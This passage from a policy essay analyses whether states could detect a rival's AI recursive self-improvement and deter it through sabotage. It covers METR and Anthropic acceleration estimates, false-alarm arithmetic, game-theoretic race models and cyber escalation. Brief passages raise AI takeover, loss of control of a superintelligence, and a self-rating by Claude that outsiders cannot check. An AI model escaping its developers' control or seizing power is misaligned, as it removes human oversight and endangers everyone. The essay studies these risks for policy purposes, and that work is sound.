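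More spying may lead a rival government to increase secrecy or spread false information that makes its project look less advanced than it is. An agent who can measure a lab's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the lab's government cannot tell whether the spying state wants to keep the race stable or win it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, because a frightened government might attack on bad intelligence even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a false alarm about a rival's progress could trigger sabotage under MAIM, whereas under Mazarr's plan, in which a state retaliates only after an attack, it would cause worry and perhaps extra spending.

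They also argue that MAIM's transparency measures would reduce these mistakes, which is probably true of measures already in place. Arnold objects that the AI-assisted inspections MAIM relies on do not exist yet and might arrive after the dangerous stage has passed. Abecassis's objection also still applies. A state needs inspections before it can make the threats meant to win them, unless rivals disclose information for their own reasons.

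### Intelligence recursion as a red line

A good red line would reduce how much a government needs to know before acting. Hendrycks's proposed line, fully automated AI research, is at least specific, and it is closely connected to the danger. He expected recursive self-improvement to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

How long it would take is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja claimed it would take months to years, in response to a fear of days to weeks that they attributed to Abecassis, although his critique for MIRI gave no figure. Arnold mentions an even faster possibility, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would take minutes, hours or days.

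Even if recursion takes months, a saboteur could not use all of that time. Suppose it lasts six months, and an agency needs two months to notice it and one more to convince the country's leaders to act. That leaves three months for the operation. Stuxnet took about two years to prepare, so three months is enough only if hackers already have access to the right systems. If recursion lasts only three weeks, it ends before the agency notices it.

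Evidence from late 2026 favors months over days, but it also exposes a weakness in the red line. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied Anthropic from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated what this implies. Her post, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes through the following steps:

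1. Capability depends on both compute and the efficiency of training methods, and AI researchers improve only the methods. To double the overall pace, methods must improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as their own labor. If the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labor. This brings the estimate to about ten times.

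The final figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar one, about 12. If it is roughly right, AI can make researchers ten times as fast while people still direct the work, without anyone crossing a red line set at full automation.

Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. Both forecasts start from November 2026, when people still supervised the research. Much less time would remain if the count started when people stopped directing it. This difference may explain part of the disagreement between forecasts of days and forecasts of months. It is also a problem for the red line, because full automation is the later starting point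 and would leave a state less time to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion comes too close to superintelligence to be a useful trigger, transparency measures could support an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. Governments could also start with an ambiguous red line and clarify it through regular talks.

The American commitment to Taiwan, which Abecassis uses to illustrate deterrence, is ambiguous only about whether the United States would fight. Both governments would know if an invasion had begun, but the start of automated research might be unclear even to the lab doing it. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with the legal term "reasonable" is limited in a different way, because a court applies the term after hearing evidence from both sides, while a government considering sabotage would mostly hear from its own spies.

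An ambiguous line may still lead a cautious builder to stay well short of where it thinks the line is. The ambiguity helps the saboteur much less, because the saboteur has to decide in a particular month whether the builder has crossed the line.

### Reading the signs in late 2026

American labs now publish some of the information a foreign agency would want. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises.

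*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

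Anthropic had therefore not started recursion by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition. But a rival that saw the share rise from 1 percent to 26 percent in six months might not want to wait for it to reach 100 percent. The rating also depends on Claude's judgment of its own role, which an outsider cannot check.

Anthropic's safety policy provides a better test of whether anyone can tell when a threshold has been crossed, because the company wrote the threshold down in advance. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI and not from extra compute or other inputs.

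Several parties with different access then judged how close the company was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) considers an "early warning threshold" for models that existed in mid-July.

| Who judged | What they could see | Judgment |
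|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly in August | Everything | AI's effect was "not yet" a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic, in the private version | Everything | Slightly under 2, but it could plausibly be over |
| METR, in November | Extensive private data | The July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |
| Anthropic, in its November stock filing | Everything | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration |
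| Cotra, in November | The public version of METR's assessment | Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already |

These judgments differ only slightly, but when a state has set a red line, a small difference in an estimate can determine whether it attacks. The range of possible values was also wide. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR's main measurement, based on an index that combines many tests, gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

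A foreign agency that could test only released models would have less evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could be read as showing that progress jumped once, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the acceleration becomes clear only after he adds the scores of unreleased models.

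The cause is as hard to establish as the speed. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts begun in 2024, offers another explanation in a post written after METR's assessment. It argues that OpenAI's pace of progress also doubled in 2024, when the company began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. In this method, models practice tasks and receive rewards for good results. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that jump. Anthropic's later jump might be the same improvement arriving a year late. If so, its progress should settle at the new pace, whereas with recursion it would keep accelerating. An agency would need many more months of data to tell which was happening.

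A company's own statements can also mislead an intelligence agency that misunderstands its terms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Suppose the head of another lab used the term for AI that helps to build its successors, and called it a major factor in the lab's recent progress. An analyst who assumed Anthropic's definition would wrongly report that the lab had crossed the red line.

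OpenAI has published a more technical signal, its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the main training run but before reinforcement learning. Pachocki released the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) despite acknowledging that it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that the loss had fallen about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

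That has a more ordinary explanation, although it looks like what recursion would produce. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used compute that was already available.

Loss can also stay nearly flat while capabilities improve rapidly. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. An agency that relied on loss would have reported no progress while OpenAI's models learned to reason. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

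A foreign agency could therefore conclude with some confidence that AI was doing much more of the research at American labs than a year earlier, and that progress had probably accelerated. This would justify watching the labs more closely. But the agency could not tell in which month a lab crossed a red line, since people with far better access could not agree on that.

### How often an alarm would be right

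An agency can have fairly good methods and still raise mostly false alarms, because real attempts at recursion are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the projects it examines are real attempts. Its methods detect 80 percent of these, but also raise an alarm over 10 percent of harmless projects. Among 1,000 projects, the results would be:

| | Real attempts | Harmless projects | Total |
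|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, so the probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30$$

If a government sabotaged every project that set off an alarm, seven in ten of its targets would be harmless. It would also miss a fifth of the real attempts.

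Watching more labs makes a false alarm more likely. If a state watches a dozen harmless labs, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 72 percent.

A second alarm from an independent source would raise the 30 percent probability to about 77 percent. But sources are often less independent than they seem. For example, a large chip order and a new power line would both fit either a secret superintelligence project or Arnold's nationwide cloud service.

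The result also depends on what the government believed beforehand. If it thought 20 percent of such projects were real attempts, the same alarm would be right two-thirds of the time. Forecasters changed their minds considerably in November 2026, so two agencies with the same intelligence could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

MAIM's escalation ladder helps here because it lets a government match its response to its confidence. An alarm that is right 30 percent of the time justifies spying more or asking the rival for an explanation, but it is a poor reason to wreck the rival's data center. A government that fears acting too late may not have the patience to limit itself to the milder steps.

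### What inspections and compute monitoring could reveal

Compute monitoring could establish how many advanced chips a country has, where they are and roughly how much electricity they use. That would make a very large project hard to hide, and it would suit Abecassis's proposal to draw the red line at the concentration of compute. Monitoring would not show what the chips were doing, and automated research looks much like serving customers from outside.

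A compute limit would also become looser as methods improved. If efficiency kept growing at the rate Patel and Han measured, which works out to a factor of about 1.9 a year, governments would have to cut the limit almost in half every year to keep it equally strict.

Pachocki suggests limits, based partly on loss, that labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Checking such a limit would require access to the models. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic fears that labs under such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better ways to train.

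METR's work at Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to a real inspection of automated research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and saw internal data on tests, compute, staffing and AI use. Even so, METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it.

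Anthropic had invited these inspectors but still removed from the public version most of the evidence they found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. It would have much more reason to keep that evidence from Chinese inspectors. MAIM's advocates imagine an AI inspector that would solve this problem by reporting only a short verdict. But if the evidence is as ambiguous as METR found, such an inspector would hide the uncertainty from the governments that had to act on its verdict.

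Inspectors might do better to check records of narrower facts, such as who started each training run, how many AI agents worked without supervision and how much compute went to AI research. Anthropic already measures how much its agents are supervised and how its compute is divided. Such records could show that people had stopped directing the research, which is close to what the recursion red line describes. A lab could defeat the check by having an employee approve every proposal without reading it.

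Interviewing employees is not a reliable shortcut. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

Inspectors can examine only the sites they know about, so they would need compute monitoring to find the others. Neither method could reveal what a government would do with a model once it had one. A data center that passed inspection could begin automated research the next day, using the same chips and model.

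## Whether threats of sabotage would produce restraint or first strikes

When two countries can sabotage each other's AI projects, neither government can be sure what the other's projects are for, so each has to act partly on what it expects the other to do. Analysts have used game theory, which studies decisions of this kind, to ask whether the two countries would refrain from sabotage. They reach opposite answers, mostly because they assign different values to the same few outcomes.

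### A single round of sabotage

Root's one-round game ends in mutual sabotage, although economic growth would be highest if both countries cooperated. The game below has the same structure, but its numbers are illustrative and are not Root's. The first number in each pair is the American payoff.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

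If Washington expects Beijing to hold back, it scores 3 by holding back too and 4 by sabotaging. If it expects sabotage, it scores 1 by holding back and 2 by sabotaging. Sabotage scores 1 point more in both cases, and the same is true for Beijing. Both countries therefore sabotage and score 2 each, although they would score 3 each if both held back. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

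This simple game treats all sabotage as the same move, from malware in a training run to a wrecked power transformer, and assumes that it carries little risk for the attacker. If the risk of failure or retaliation lowered the attacker's payoff by a further 1.5, sabotage would yield 2.5 against a restrained rival and 0.5 against a hostile one. Holding back would then be better in both cases. Mutual sabotage is therefore plausible for small, deniable operations but doubtful for attacks that could start a war.

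### Restraint when the rivals meet again

Rivals who expect to face each other repeatedly can punish an attack later, which gives each a reason to hold back now. In one such strategy, which game theorists call a "grim trigger", each country holds back until the other sabotages it, and then sabotages the other forever.

Whether the threat works depends on how much a government cares about the future. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). An attack brings 4 now and 2 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when

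$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 0.5$$

A government that values the next round at least half as much as this one will hold back, provided it expects its rival to do the same.

Suppose the contest may end after each round with probability *q*, with no payoffs afterward. The next round is then worth only δ(1 − *q*) times as much as the current one. For a patient government with a discount factor δ of 0.9, restraint holds when 0.9(1 − *q*) is at least 0.5, so it fails once *q* exceeds about 44 percent.

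The threat of punishment can deter an attack only if there is time left to carry it out. If both governments know which round is the last, neither can punish an attack in that round, so both attack. Foreseeing this, they have nothing to lose by attacking in the round before, and the same reasoning leads back to the first round. An uncertain ending undermines restraint less, but restraint still weakens as the end seems closer, even if it is not. If Washington believed that Beijing expected superintelligence to end the contest within months, it would have reason to doubt Chinese restraint even if it thought Beijing was wrong.

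The assumption that nothing follows the ending is generous to restraint, since a race to superintelligence presumably has a winner. Suppose winning is worth *W*, and two restrained rivals are equally likely to win, but a lone saboteur has a 70 percent chance if the contest ends in the round of its attack. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint holds when

$$\frac{0.9(1-q)}{1-0.9(1-q)} \ge 1 + 0.2qW$$

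The left side is what the attacker loses through permanent retaliation. The right side is its immediate gain of 1 plus the value of its better chance of winning.

| Value of winning | Restraint fails when the chance of an ending each round exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 30 | 22% |
| 100 | 13% |

If a first strike raised the attacker's chance of winning to 90 percent, the last figure would fall from 13 percent to about 9.

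This may help explain why repeated play worsens the rivalry in Root's model. In the illustrative game, the "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes that Root adds would also make it harder to restrain a government with threats about later rounds. A decisive weapon makes winning more valuable, and a preemptive strike makes the attacker more likely to win.

The length of a round, meaning the time a victim needs to discover an attack and respond, matters as much as the size of the prize. If the contest has a 5 percent chance of ending each month, it has a 46 percent chance of ending within a year. A country that notices sabotage within a month can threaten punishment while the race is probably still on, but one that needs a year may be too late, even in the version with no prize. Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years. Covert sabotage, the easiest kind to carry out, is therefore also the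 hardest to deter by threatening punishment in later rounds.

Permanent retaliation also means that one mistaken accusation would end restraint for good. AI projects suffer many faults that look like sabotage. If each round carried a 10 percent chance that one side wrongly blamed the other, restraint would have a 35 percent chance of lasting ten rounds. Governments could agree to retaliate briefly and then forgive, but a milder punishment deters less.

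A long race is not obviously safe either. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. The repeated game supports Kreps only in part. More rounds give rivals more chances to misjudge each other, but also give each side more to lose by attacking.

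### Choosing whether to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a separate RAND paper, models a race in which the countries cannot attack each other. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict.

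The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating against a careful rival. For example, if being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the careful country has a 30 percent chance of winning, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the cost is 30, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which neither country wants to accelerate alone but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

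In this model, sabotage would change *x*, the careful country's chance of finishing first against a faster rival. If the careful country could sabotage its rival, *x* might rise from 30 to 40 percent. The gain from accelerating would then fall from 16 to 8, and a shared cost of 10 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. This is close to what MAIM's advocates hope for. But the accelerating country could use sabotage too, and if it reduced *x* to 20 percent, the gain from accelerating would rise to 24. The ability to sabotage therefore encourages restraint only if it helps the careful country more than the one that is racing.

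Restraint also requires the two governments to agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that they do, and list this as a limitation of the model. Suppose Washington thinks the shared cost is 30 and Beijing thinks it is 5. Beijing then accelerates whatever Washington does. Once Washington expects this, it prefers to accelerate too, because it will bear the shared cost either way.

In the repeated version of the game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives and ends the game. If each country sticks to a fixed pace and does not respond to the other's past choices, cooperation requires careful development to yield a higher payoff than acceleration in the rounds before AGI arrives. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 10, the difference has to be about 0.7 per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 6 per round if the chance is 50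 percent. Companies that accelerate may well earn more in the meantime, in which case this kind of cooperation fails.

A grim trigger can sustain cooperation under weaker conditions. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, mutual care only has to be better for both countries than mutual acceleration. But the trigger can't deter acceleration if neither country can tell when the other has sped up. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation will need reliable ways to verify what each country is doing.

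### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that advocates of racing use the wrong game to model the competition between states. They grant the advocates' two main assumptions, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act to survive. But a technology that could defeat every army would also be catastrophic if it escaped its owner's control. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. If the project succeeded, the few people controlling it could overthrow their own government. A state that weighed these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected its rival to.

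Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. The table compares their payoffs with two sets from *Against racing to AGI*. The first set represents the case for racing, and the second is revised to reflect the dangers of racing and doubt about whether the winner could dominate.

| Payoffs from | Both hold back | One races: racer's payoff | One races: rival's payoff | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
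| *Against racing to AGI*, case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| *Against racing to AGI*, revised | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Changing the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 removes the incentive to race against a restrained rival, and *Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing still yields the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and a higher one if the rival races. A cautious government would therefore still race unless cooperation brought some additional benefit, and the paper argues that it would bring several.

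In Katzke and Futerman's version, a government does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They say their argument would still hold if the preference for mutual restraint were much milder, but restraint would then require far more trust. If the payoff for mutual restraint were 2.5 instead of 10, a government would have to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back.

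They also show how a state can build superintelligence despite thinking it might cause human extinction. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of an American superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, they will build. They will not build if inspections reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman put most of their hope in verification.

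They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is probably too optimistic. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, argue that military and civilian uses of AI are so intertwined that monitoring would expose both countries' military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks.

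Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on shared danger producing restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because it assumes that a state cannot reduce the danger by waiting. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the result a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. Preemption here means launching an unfinished, unsafe AGI, not attacking the rival. Fear of losing may therefore lead a state to launch a dangerous system of its own, and sabotage by a rival would be only one more reason to hurry.

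In these models, shared danger discourages a state from racing if its rival is also likely to hold back, but has little effect once the rival seems certain to race. Their conclusions differ over which situation governments are in. *Against racing to AGI* called it implausible in July 2025 that any actor was certain to race, and warned that racing could persuade a rival to start. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence. Leonard Dung contributed to both papers and to the one by Rendall and colleagues, so the three should not count as fully independent support.

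No one has measured the payoffs in these models, and *Against racing to AGI* tells readers to pay attention to the order of its numbers and little else. Readers can use such models to check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions and to see which assumption would have to change to reach a different one, but not to learn whether Chinese or American leaders value mutual restraint at 2.5 or 10.

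### Promises that a winner could not keep

Two governments may both prefer a peaceful deal and still fail to make one. James Fearon gave the standard explanation, which political scientists call a commitment problem, in a 1995 article on the causes of war. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later, so its rival may fight while it still has a chance.

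Imagine two countries that will share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fought a war today, each would have an even chance of winning all the benefits, and each would lose 10 in the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 to each country, while an equal split is worth 500, so both prefer to share. Now suppose that one of them will have superintelligence after the first year and will be able to take whatever it wants. Even if it sincerely promises to keep sharing, nothing will force it to keep the promise. The most it can hand over before then is the first year's 100, so its rival does better by fighting, which is worth 490.

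*Against racing to AGI* applies this reasoning to AI, and finds preventive war especially plausible when a state will not or cannot credibly commit to not using AGI for domination. MAIM offers a partial substitute for such a commitment. A rival does not have to trust a builder whose project stays exposed to sabotage, because the rival can still stop the project. But Mazarr warns that a superintelligence could block sabotage, so the rival might lose this protection just when it needs it.

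Sabotage is also less decisive than a victory in the example's war. An operation that delays superintelligence by a year leaves the saboteur facing the same choice a year later, against a victim that is probably better defended. The saboteur has a commitment problem too. If China demanded that the United States stop an AI project, American leaders would want assurance that China would also stop and would not keep making demands.

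Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House collection disputes how far AI would shift power, which makes his 1995 argument less applicable to AI. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can bid very high when its survival is at stake. In the example above, peace becomes possible again if nuclear weapons let the weaker country keep at least 44 in each year after the first, since the first year's 100 and nine years at 44 total 496. Fearon therefore thinks the fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify preemptive attacks.

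In the next chapter, Karl Mueller looks for ways to make peace more attractive. A government deciding whether to attack compares the attack with what it expects if it does nothing. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that strategic desperation led into a disastrous war. A government in that position may attack even if it expects to do badly, so threatening it further may not help. Offering it transparency or a share of the technology might help, though Mueller thinks such offers are currently more promising for other countries than for the United States and China.

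Offers to share AI's benefits would still face a commitment problem, because a dominant winner could break a promise to share them after the race. Offers of earlier benefits, such as access to current models or joint control of a data center, would be more believable.

### How cheap attacks could encourage striking first

The commitment problem gives the weaker side a reason to attack early. Mueller points out that the leader may also have a reason, since a country that had already developed AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its advantage.

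A defender might also attack the means of sabotage. Mueller includes preventive attacks on an adversary's offensive capabilities among the ways to protect an AI project. The hackers and stolen access that let Beijing threaten an American project would be targets for Washington, and Washington's would be targets for Beijing. Stolen access can also disappear with a routine software update. A government that expected to lose its access soon would have a reason to use it, even if it would have preferred to wait and bargain.

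MAIM's advocates value cyberweapons as an alternative to bombing, but Katzke and Futerman warn that a non-nuclear option could make a preemptive attack more likely by seeming less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. A state might accept the risk of a limited attack because it expected the fighting to stay limited. Both claims can be true, since cyberweapons may make a government less likely to use missiles but more likely to attack at all.

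Hidden intrusions could either discourage or encourage a broader attack. Fearon reasons that if each side suspects the other has penetrated its military systems, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work, which he thinks could be a mild force for peace. Rendall and colleagues worry about unsuspected intrusions, because a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its forces were already compromised, and both sides might then expect to win. The effect therefore depends more on what each government believes about its own networks than on how many intrusions have taken place.

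Games with human players also offer evidence, though it is not strong. Katzke and Futerman predict preemptive attacks, citing the Intelligence Rising games, where they say runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. The facilitators' own review gives no count of such attacks. The exercises Abecassis describes look more like Root's mutual sabotage than restraint or war. Players can invent moves that a two-choice model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's work while damaging it, but they face no real consequences for attacking.

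The danger of a physical first strike grows if cyber sabotage stops working. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a country racing to develop AI. Its rivals can copy the work and keep pace if they can spy on the project, but they may attack it if they can't. The usual defense against spying is to concentrate the work in a few isolated sites, which also makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

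*Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI-assisted defenses kept saboteurs out of a project, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles. They might mistakenly believe that a data center was training the most advanced model yet and fire on it to uphold deterrence.

This could happen even without perfect security, because a rival might be able to penetrate the project but not do enough damage to stop it. According to the paper, even states with strong cyber capabilities have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks during wars. A single frightened, nuclear-armed state with a weak cyber force would also be enough, since it could have to choose between firing missiles and accepting the project years before the United States or China did.

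## Whether sabotage would escalate to war

Few cyber operations bring two governments close to military strikes. A state whose hackers had failed might fire missiles at a rival's data center, but several things have to go wrong first, and the victim usually has chances to stop the escalation.

### From an intrusion to a missile

A victim cannot retaliate for sabotage that it has mistaken for a faulty chip, so escalation normally starts with discovery. Even then, both governments may prefer to keep quiet, because the victim can repair the damage without looking weak and the saboteur avoids having to answer for it. Secrecy is harder to maintain in the United States than in China. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, unless the attorney general grants a delay on security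 grounds. Once an attack is public, the president has to justify any decision not to respond.

Working out who was responsible for a cyberattack can take weeks or months. The delay gives leaders time to calm down, but they may also decide whom to blame without proof. In a race between two countries, each would suspect the other immediately, and a third country could exploit that suspicion. Russian hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics with malware built to look North Korean. Analysts recognized the deception, but a government that expected its rival to reach superintelligence within weeks might not wait for that kind of analysis.

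A government that finds an intruder also has to guess whether the aim was espionage or sabotage. In December 2020, American officials learned that Russian intelligence had entered government networks through an update from the software company SolarWinds. One senator called the breach "virtually a declaration of war". The evidence pointed to espionage, and the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. In February 2024, American agencies concluded that Chinese hackers inside power, water and transport networks were preparing to disrupt them in a future conflict. The public response was still mild, with officials removing malware from hijacked routers and warning the networks' operators.

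Leaders might be less patient if they thought an intruder could wreck a decisive training run the next day. Shared computers also make leaders more likely to misread an intrusion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Pentagon command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. An intruder looking for an AI lab's files inside a cloud company could therefore seem to be preparing an attack on the American armed forces.

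Malware can also spread further than its makers intended. In 2017, Russian malware called NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, hit companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. Western governments answered with sanctions and criminal charges, so they can evidently tolerate very large financial losses. They would find deaths much harder to tolerate, and a saboteur who shut down a power plant to stop a training run might also cut off a hospital. Attackers can reduce the risk by making their code check what it has reached before it acts, as the makers of fast16 did, but that does not help if the target is the electricity supply.

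The victim may retaliate against something unrelated to AI. After Stuxnet, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran flooded American banks' websites with traffic and wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Iran had no comparable American enrichment plant to sabotage, so it chose targets it could reach. Each new kind of target gives more people a reason to demand a response. This exchange stayed in cyberspace, perhaps because Iran had more to lose from a war than the United States did.

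Iran's nuclear program is also the best example of a move from cyber to physical attack. Neither the United States nor Israel bombed Natanz until June 2025, about 15 years after Stuxnet became public. The sabotage did not cause those air strikes and may have delayed them, but it did not resolve the underlying dispute.

The same move against a nuclear-armed rival would be far more dangerous. One raid would also achieve little, because delaying the rival's program by years could require hitting several dozen sites. An escalation ladder that both sides understood might reassure the victim, as MAIM's advocates hope, but it might also convince the victim that missile strikes would come next.

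### The record of cyber conflict

Researchers have generally found that cyber operations between rival states rarely lead to military retaliation. Most victims do nothing in public, or respond with sanctions, criminal charges or hacking of their own. The damage is usually temporary and seldom kills anyone, and doubt about who did it, or why, often allows both sides to back away. Governments have also used hacking as a substitute for force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, and American hackers reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

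Those disputes rarely involved a government that thought it was about to lose everything. States also tended to choose operations they expected to get away with, so the low rate of escalation partly reflects their caution.

Small acts of sabotage against an AI lab would probably be met with restraint, as cyberattacks usually are, because a corrupted checkpoint kills nobody and the lab can restore an earlier one. But that restraint has depended on both sides caring more about avoiding war than about the target. A saboteur that believes its survival is at stake has a strong reason to try something worse if its first operation fails. The victim may also fear for its survival if it concludes that the saboteur is holding it back in order to overtake it.

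A long campaign also carries more risk of war than a single operation. If each operation had a 1 percent chance of starting a war (an invented figure) and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one war from 20 operations would be 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18 percent. Cyber sabotage probably delays a rival by only weeks or months at a time, so a state that wanted years of delay would need a long campaign. Stokes may therefore be right that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, even if a series would.

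### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

States have already attacked data centers with weapons, though not to slow a rival's AI. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services. A drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too, according to the company's account in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

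AWS divides each region into separate zones so that one failure does not shut down the whole region. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. It cites the Uptime Institute, a data center research organization, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size.

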